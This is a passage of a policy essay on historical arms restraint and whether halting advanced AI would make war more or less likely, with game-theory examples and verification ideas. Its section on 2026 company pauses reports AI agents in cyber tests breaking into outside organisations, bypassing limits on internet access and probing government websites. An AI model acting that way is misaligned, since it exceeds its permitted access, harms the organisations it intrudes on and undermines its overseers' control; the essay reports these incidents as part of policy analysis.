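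Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, thought the treaty was a good bargain because his country could not afford to outbuild the United States. The treaty's 5 to 3 ratio also limited the Americans. Other Japanese officers saw it as a humiliation.

### What the treaty stopped and what it moved elsewhere

The treaty ended the battleship race. The United States abandoned 11 unfinished capital ships and turned two others into aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted two of its own, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*.

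Rivals could check compliance fairly easily because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard. They could count ships but not easily weigh them, and several Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit of 10,000 tons. The navies also competed in ship types the treaty had left unrestricted. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so governments built more of them until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set limits for the United States, Britain and Japan.

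The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan, where naval officers and nationalists accused the government of giving in to foreigners. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and he died the following year. Officers who opposed the limits gradually took control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and from the end of 1936 no treaty limited its navy.

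Japan was already designing the *Yamato*, which would be almost twice the size the treaty had allowed. Work on the ship began in November 1937, but the navy did not commission it until just after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American carrier aircraft sank it in 1945. The new battleships Japan built after openly abandoning the treaty limits therefore gave it little military advantage.

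### Did the treaty or its end do more to cause the Pacific war?

Critics of the treaty say it left the United States too weak to deter Japan. It barred the Americans from fortifying Guam or strengthening their bases in the Philippines, and Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 while the limits were still in force. This criticism has some merit, but the treaty did not cause all of the weakness, because Congress declined for years to build the ships the limits allowed and authorised a fleet of full treaty size only in 1934.

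With the limits gone, Congress approved an expansion of the American navy by about 70 per cent after Japan invaded the rest of China in 1937 and Germany defeated France in 1940. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would be about 70 per cent as strong as America's in late 1941, but only about 30 per cent as strong by 1944. A power shift like this gives a state a motive for preventive war. As Kato had foreseen, a treaty ratio of 60 per cent would have been much better for Japan than 30 per cent.

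The end of the treaty probably contributed more to the war in 1941 than the treaty did, because the race that followed gave Japan a reason to act quickly. Neither was the main cause. Japan and the United States were quarrelling over China, and the American oil embargo gave Japan less time to act than the shipbuilding programme did. If Japan had been content with its existing empire, it would have had less reason to leave the treaty or to attack.

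Without the treaty, Japan might also have been able to fight sooner, or it might have been too far behind the United States to risk war. In 1921 the United States had 15 capital ships under construction and the money to finish them, so the gap could have opened long before 1941. But Congress was already reluctant to pay, and nobody can say whether it would have kept funding new ships.

### The three decisions compared

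| | Hydrogen bomb | Biological weapons | Battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's response | Soviet programme already under way | Soviet Union joined a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Japan largely complied, then left with notice |
| Ease of inspection | Large tests were detectable from abroad, but research was not | Very hard, because weapons work resembled medical work | Easy to count ships, harder to check their weight |
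| Value of a lead | Limited while the other side had many fission bombs | Limited while the weapons were secret and the victim had nuclear weapons | Large, according to most admirals in 1922 |
| Outcome | Both countries built it | American restraint lasted despite the cheating | Almost 15 years of limits, then a race and a war |

One-sided American restraint does not seem to have persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back on biological weapons, and Sakharov thought it would have failed with the hydrogen bomb too. But both cases involved the Soviet Union, so they are not independent tests, and a less secretive or suspicious government might have responded differently.

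A country that holds back can stay safe even if it fails to persuade its rival to do the same. The United States stayed safe for two decades while the Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons, and York estimated that it could have safely started later on the hydrogen bomb. In both cases, a large American nuclear arsenal made a Soviet lead less valuable.

The naval treaty worked better while it lasted because each side gave something up and could see most of what the others were doing. Its weakness was that Japan could leave legally. Japan had to give two years' notice, which left the other countries time to respond, though they were slow to do so.

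### Other technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt

These three decisions are famous, and a list of famous decisions may leave out many quieter ones, because a cancelled proposal may survive only in an archive. Teller, for example, thought about a 10,000-megaton bomb, but nobody built it. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years on nuclear-powered aircraft before giving up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered scattering radioactive dust as a weapon and abandoned the idea, even though no treaty banned it. Governments also ended most of their research on using the weather as a weapon, and a 1977 treaty now prohibits hostile weather modification.

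People who expect technology to be unstoppable may therefore underestimate how often people stop developing it. But it is hard to tell why they stop. Early electric cars appear on some lists of restraint, with their decline attributed to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine. A simpler explanation is that their batteries stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. The aircraft reactor was heavy, dangerous and expensive, so its cancellation may reflect good engineering judgment more than restraint.

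AI Impacts looked for clearer cases, in which somebody passed up a large benefit because of concerns about risk or ethics. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
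| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | Vaccines more than a month earlier, worth billions or trillions of dollars | Ethical rules and the committees that enforce them |

These figures are rough, and people who worry more about accidents or side effects would dispute some of them. Still, the cases suggest that social disapproval and regulation together can hold back a very valuable technology. Scientists had the most influence before a technology had an industry behind it. In geoengineering, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years after a leading journal editor broke the taboo on studying it.

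Heninger's cases also show how a ban on using a technology can slow its development. Engineers learned from each nuclear power plant how to build the next one more cheaply, until about 1970, when opposition and regulation began to reduce the number of new plants. Opponents of geoengineering objected that nobody had shown it to be safe, but blocking small experiments made it harder to find out.

AI Impacts' main reason to doubt its own conclusion is that the people who could have built these technologies might not have received the benefits. A drug company, for example, would not have earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month earlier. None of the three cases is a contest between hostile states, either. Italy, for example, could give up nuclear power without fearing that France would use its reactors to conquer it. AI Impacts includes various weapons on a longer list of possible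 cases, but says it has not investigated them.

### Was restraint cheap?

A sceptic can object that governments give up only the weapons they don't much want. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable. Battleships looked decisive in 1922, but aircraft sank many of them in the Second World War. The hydrogen bomb was the most powerful of the three, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built it. On this view, the record shows that restraint is easy when governments give up little by it, and is weak evidence of what they would do with a weapon that matters to them.

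The objection is strong for biological weapons, since their limited military usefulness was one of Nixon's main reasons for renouncing them, but it may be overstated even there. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread disease across a very large area, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth a vast secret programme. A technology may also look useless partly because people stopped improving it.

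The objection is weaker for battleships than it looks in hindsight. A weapon's value should be judged by how it seemed when governments decided to limit it, and in 1922 they saw battleships as the main measure of naval power. The United States passed up a lead it could probably have won, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet than two of its rivals. The limits still left each country enough battleships to fight with, so a complete ban would have required a much larger sacrifice.

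## Would holding back advanced AI make war more or less likely?

Governments would give up more by halting advanced AI than they did under the naval treaty, because the systems that might win wars might also cure diseases and make countries richer. Superintelligence does not exist yet and no state has gone to war over it, so the evidence is mostly arguments, simple models and comparisons with older weapons.

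### The case that delay is dangerous

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from the American research organisation RAND, disagree about whether speed or delay is the greater danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues against delay because she thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when everyone knows it is coming but nobody can tell how close their rivals are. Satellites can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters. A state that can't tell what a rival has will assume the worst, and may decide it is safer to strike early than to wait. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long time for such mistakes.

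She also thinks AGI could help governments avoid war once they have it. It might, for example, simulate a blockade and warn leaders that a rival would misread a move they intended as defensive.

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can see published test results, the amount of computing power each side uses and some details of new models. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out. Her argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a slow programme that both sides could watch would remove the uncertainty too. The crises she cites over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 also fit her case poorly, because they came after the bomb had arrived. The missile gap supports her better, since American fears eased once satellites showed how few missiles the Soviets had, but it supports transparency rather than faster development.

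Developing advanced AI faster would reduce the chance of war only if it shortened the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raised the yearly risk. To use invented numbers, if every year of uncertainty carried a 0.5 per cent chance of war, the total chance over 20 years would be about 9.5 per cent. Finishing in five years would reduce it to about 2.5 per cent. But if the rush raised the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the total over those five years would be about 9.6 per cent, roughly the same as over 20 years at the slower pace.

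Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects a rush to do that, though his chapter does not discuss Kreps's. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there will be no decades of uncertainty to shorten. He says some companies used to hold new models back for many months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Armed forces under similar pressure might hand more decisions to machines. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can step in. He also notes that the Cold War rivals had years to learn to live with each other's weapons, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks.

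Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track computing power and agree on how to test AI systems. They disagree about whether competition will make this easier or harder.

### The case that racing is the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing also implies a risk of war. Americans who want to race usually assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. If so, China understands it too, and would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival. The shift in power, which matters for the preventive-war condition, would be enormous, and China would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

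China might not use force against the United States if it did not grasp what superintelligence would do, but then there would be little reason to race China. The United States could try to hide the project, but huge data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal. China might also wait because it expected to win, but only if the race was so close that neither side had time for safety. The American lead would disappear if China could steal the results, and China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't.

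In one example, the American government estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would not build if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, or if building carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, a risk the example leaves out.

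In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state that joins an AI race may lose it, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. War could start in several ways besides a deliberate attack on data centres. A government falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Secret cyberattacks might leave one side weaker than it knew, so both sides would enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also make a confrontation over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous.

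Some people doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. China does not talk in public as if it were, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. If they are right, an American rush to build superintelligence could prompt China to start racing. But public behaviour is weak evidence, since the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in secret. Critics of an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence also pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build it with investments of more than $53 billion, though this was the company's plan and not the Chinese government's.

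### How likely is an attack?

The argument that racing leads to war depends on somebody attacking. Burdette and Demelash, also writing for RAND, think an attack is unlikely, and Rendall and colleagues accept several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from training software. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders might feel differently if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over missiles in Cuba in 1962.

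Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to defend a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is plausible because a state that is behind has to attack a stronger rival on a guess about the future, while a state with a monopoly knows what it would lose and may have less to fear from retaliation. If they are right, the danger is greatest after someone has gained a monopoly. Restraint by one state would then do little to reduce the danger, since it would only help decide which state held the monopoly. An agreement that kept anyone from getting a monopoly would do more.

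Simulations provide some evidence that the side that is behind in an AI race may attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force. But players don't face the real losses of a war, so they may be more willing to use force than governments would be.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

All of this matters much less if nuclear weapons would still protect a state whose rival had superintelligence. Fearon argues in his chapter for the RAND volume that they would. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of those fired back.

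Either would be extremely hard. Suppose an AI-directed attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 nuclear weapons. The chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success.

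A cyberattack on the command system might disable all the weapons at once, in which case the attacker's chance of success would be far higher than calculated. Fearon replies that states can cut these systems off from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. States can also add decoys, move their weapons unpredictably or deliver them by routes that missile defences don't cover. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

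Rendall and colleagues object that guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal is like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. They are right that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely. But the same ignorance is a reason not to be confident that AI would bring a decisive advantage, and the case for racing depends on that confidence more than the case against racing does.

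Fearon's argument weakens the predictions of war on both sides, as the table shows.

| | If AI could defeat a nuclear power | If nuclear deterrence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | The state that is behind has a reason to attack the leader | Costly, with more dangerous crises, but little reason for preventive war |
| One holds back | It may have to attack or submit | It loses wealth and influence, but its rival still can't safely invade |
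| Both hold back | Each fears secret work by the other | Cheating gains much less |

Nuclear deterrence would not protect everyone. Fearon expects AI to help with more limited conquests, and gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Even if AI only seemed to threaten nuclear arsenals, the countries that have them would build more weapons and might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

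### Beliefs that matter even if they are false

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out that leaders act on what they believe AI will do. A disarming strike guided by AI might be impossible, but a government that feared one could still attack to prevent it. Officials have acted on mistaken beliefs about weapons before, including the missile gap and the hafnium bomb.

Mueller therefore advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could follow this advice, because AI companies make large claims to attract investors and get more attention than the government does. The Chinese government also hears Americans tell Congress that the winner of the race will dominate the world.

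He adds that Chinese leaders may not want to attack. They might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive research, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Destroying American laboratories would make no sense under that plan.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would watch its rivals for AI projects that might bring a decisive advantage. If it found one, it could respond with spying, then hidden sabotage of the software, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort it could bomb data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to start such a project, so states would restrain one another without a treaty.

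The proposal has the advantage of dealing with rivals who don't trust each other. It may also describe what states would do anyway. But Mueller and other RAND researchers have raised serious objections.

Sabotage threatens the leader in an AI race more than its rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, note that a state that is behind might be glad to exchange attacks. Because it has less to lose, the threat of retaliation in kind would not deter it. The leader would have to threaten something worse, such as an attack on the rival's armed forces or economy, and that could start the war it was trying to prevent.

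Sabotage may also fail, because American AI work is spread across several companies and many sites. Damaging one data centre might cause only a short delay. Mueller notes that a government that wanted to keep its AI industry vulnerable, to reassure its rivals, would have trouble persuading private companies to agree. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, made both superpowers vulnerable whether or not they wanted to be, because a few warheads do so much damage and missiles are so hard to stop. Hidden attacks can also be hard to trace. An attacker that expects to escape blame has little reason to fear retaliation, and a victim may blame the wrong country.

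The plan also requires each state to know how close its rival is to success. Attacking too early could start a war over a project that would have failed, as in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, and waiting too long could make the attack pointless. Both states would go through Kreps's period of uncertainty having announced that they were ready to strike.

Brundage would also keep military threats in reserve, but to enforce agreed safety standards. He thinks such threats are less dangerous because everyone would know before any attack which rule the target had broken. This reduces the risk of a mistake, provided the target agreed to the rule and other states can prove the violation. Otherwise, the target seems unlikely to regard the attack any differently.

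### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a different kind of restraint, in which the United States builds powerful AI but convinces its rivals that it would never "trample" them, meaning use the AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that believed this would have less reason to attack first.

This is an extreme form of a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why a rival might not believe a promise. First, the reward for breaking it could be enormous. A government that breaks its word usually suffers some harm, such as a damaged reputation or lost trade, but that harm might look trivial to a country that AI had made richer and stronger than all the others combined. Second, governments change. A rival may trust the present American leaders and still fear their successors, or fear what power would do to them.

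Public promises may be especially weak here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest put more hope in arrangements that would make it difficult for a government to violate other countries' sovereignty even if it wanted to. They discuss writing respect for that sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from acquiring certain abilities. Some of their ideas depend on technology that nobody has invented.

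Reassurance may prevent a war even if a rival doesn't fully believe it, because the rival is unlikely to be sure that it is in danger. It would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival gives these a 40, 50 and 50 per cent chance, each assuming the ones before it. The overall chance that the United States will destroy its government is then 10 per cent. If American measures lowered the third figure from 50 to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 4 per cent. That could be enough to prevent an attack if the rival would attack at anything above 5 per cent.

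### When would a state choose to halt?

People who call a halt unrealistic usually say that each state would do better by racing, whatever the others did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game-theory model to argue that whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

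In the game, two states each choose whether to race or to pause for a time and then develop AI as safely as possible, so a state that pauses may still win. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by *C*, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

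Suppose, for example, that *W* is 1 and that two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. These chances are invented. The paper's formulas also allow for one state being ahead and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

- If both pause, each expects 0.5.
- If a state races while its rival pauses, it expects 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or 0.765 − 0.135*C*.
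- If it pauses while its rival races, it wins safely 10 per cent of the time but shares the risk of the rival's catastrophe, so it expects 0.1 − 0.135*C*.
- If both race, each expects 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
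| 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.58 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 25 | 0.50 | −2.61 | −3.28 | −3.33 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is below about 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 22, it is a stag hunt, and above about 22, a state should pause even if its rival races. Pausing is easier when the prize for winning is smaller. For example, if the loser still gets 0.3 because it shares in the new medicines, the two thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 15.

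Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leading state pauses and its rival races. Suppose the leader wins 90 per cent of the time when both make the same choice and 70 per cent when it pauses and the rival races. If *C* is 2 and the rival races, the leader expects 0.61 from pausing and 0.47 from racing. If the leader pauses, the rival expects 0.17 from racing and 0.1 from pausing. The leader therefore does better by pausing, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 4.5 per cent, but the rival still races, much as the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after Nixon gave them up.

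Unlike this game, RAND's *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the money AI earns long before anyone reaches AGI, so a state that halts gives up income as well as a chance of winning. The model also allows for different beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive. Roussel and colleagues describe the model as covering both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

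In the example, when *C* is 5 and racing brings no such income, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 38 per cent likely to pause. If racing earns 0.3 along the way, the state needs to be 83 per cent sure that its rival will pause. Above 0.41, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A pact that stopped only the most dangerous research and let companies keep selling existing AI would avoid much of this problem.

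Neither result directly shows whether holding back prevents war, because war is not one of the game's outcomes. States would have more reason to pause than the table shows if racing could provoke an attack, and less if pausing could tempt a rival to attack or make threats.

The game also casts some doubt on Kreps's preference for clarity. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Clear evidence that superintelligence was within reach might reduce misunderstandings but still lead both governments to speed up development.

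### Checking a halt, and escaping from one

In a stag hunt, inspections do not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman argue that the worse a race would be, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival is keeping its word. In the example without extra income, the confidence it needs falls from 67 per cent when *C* is 3 to 14 per cent when *C* is 10. This holds because a catastrophe would hit both sides. If the main fear is that a cheating rival would conquer everyone else, a state needs to be more certain, because the rival would not share the harm.

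Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating without learning so much that they expose a country's defences. Arms control specialists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this makes AI as a whole almost impossible to limit by treaty, because civilian and military systems look alike and both sides will use AI throughout their economies and armed forces. They suggest that the leading states and companies instead form a kind of cartel that would require military AI to carry identifying marks or use distinctive hardware.

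Limits on superintelligence may be easier to check than limits on AI in general, because training the most powerful systems currently takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Brundage proposes accounting for how computing power is used. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if inspectors know where the chips are and what most of them have been doing, little computing power is left for secret work. He accepts that outside signs such as electricity use would not be enough to show whether a data centre was doing something forbidden.

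Suppose a forbidden training run needs a million chips for 100 days, and a state has hidden 50,000 chips from inspectors. The run would take the state 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a run that began three years later would take only 250 days on the same chips. An agreement would therefore have to limit research as well as chips, or tighten its limits as methods improved. Rendall and colleagues warn that in the long run people may be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

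A state could also leave the agreement openly. Unlike the battleships that navies scrapped in the 1920s, the data centres would still exist and be running other software, and engineers could switch them back to training within days. This resembles Schelling's fear about former nuclear powers, although a training run would still take time and the other side could restart its own. The danger again depends on whether a lead of a few months could be decisive.

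### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted some cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

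OpenAI stopped again in September, saying it would pause training, testing and some uses of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

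Competitors continued to introduce new models. Anthropic released one on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI for the pauses. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Its revenue had been growing quickly, so this doesn't show that investors liked the pauses.

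President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

These pauses are weak evidence about what would happen if states held back. They lasted weeks, the companies meant to resume, and each was dealing with its own security problem. A company that falls behind may lose customers, but it does not risk invasion. OpenAI paused but the United States as a whole did not, so China had no new opening to exploit and no new reason to feel safe. The absence of a war is almost no evidence either, because if the chance of war between the two countries were 1 per cent a year, the chance in any ten weeks would be only about 0.2 per cent.

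The pauses show that a leading company can stop a large training run and restart it without collapsing. They may also have changed how officials judge the danger, the most important factor in Roussel and colleagues' game. But a foreign government may not see a company's decision as independent of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore see a pause as a government manoeuvre, much as it called the companies' slowdown proposals a Cold War tactic.

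### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

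The channel for incidents that the two governments announced could prevent some wars, even though it came without a limit on training, inspections or a promise to hold back. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, a quick explanation might keep officials from treating it as an attack. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them, so this channel has come early. But neither government will learn from it how close the other is to superintelligence. Kreps fears that uncertainty most, and a preventive attack would depend on it.
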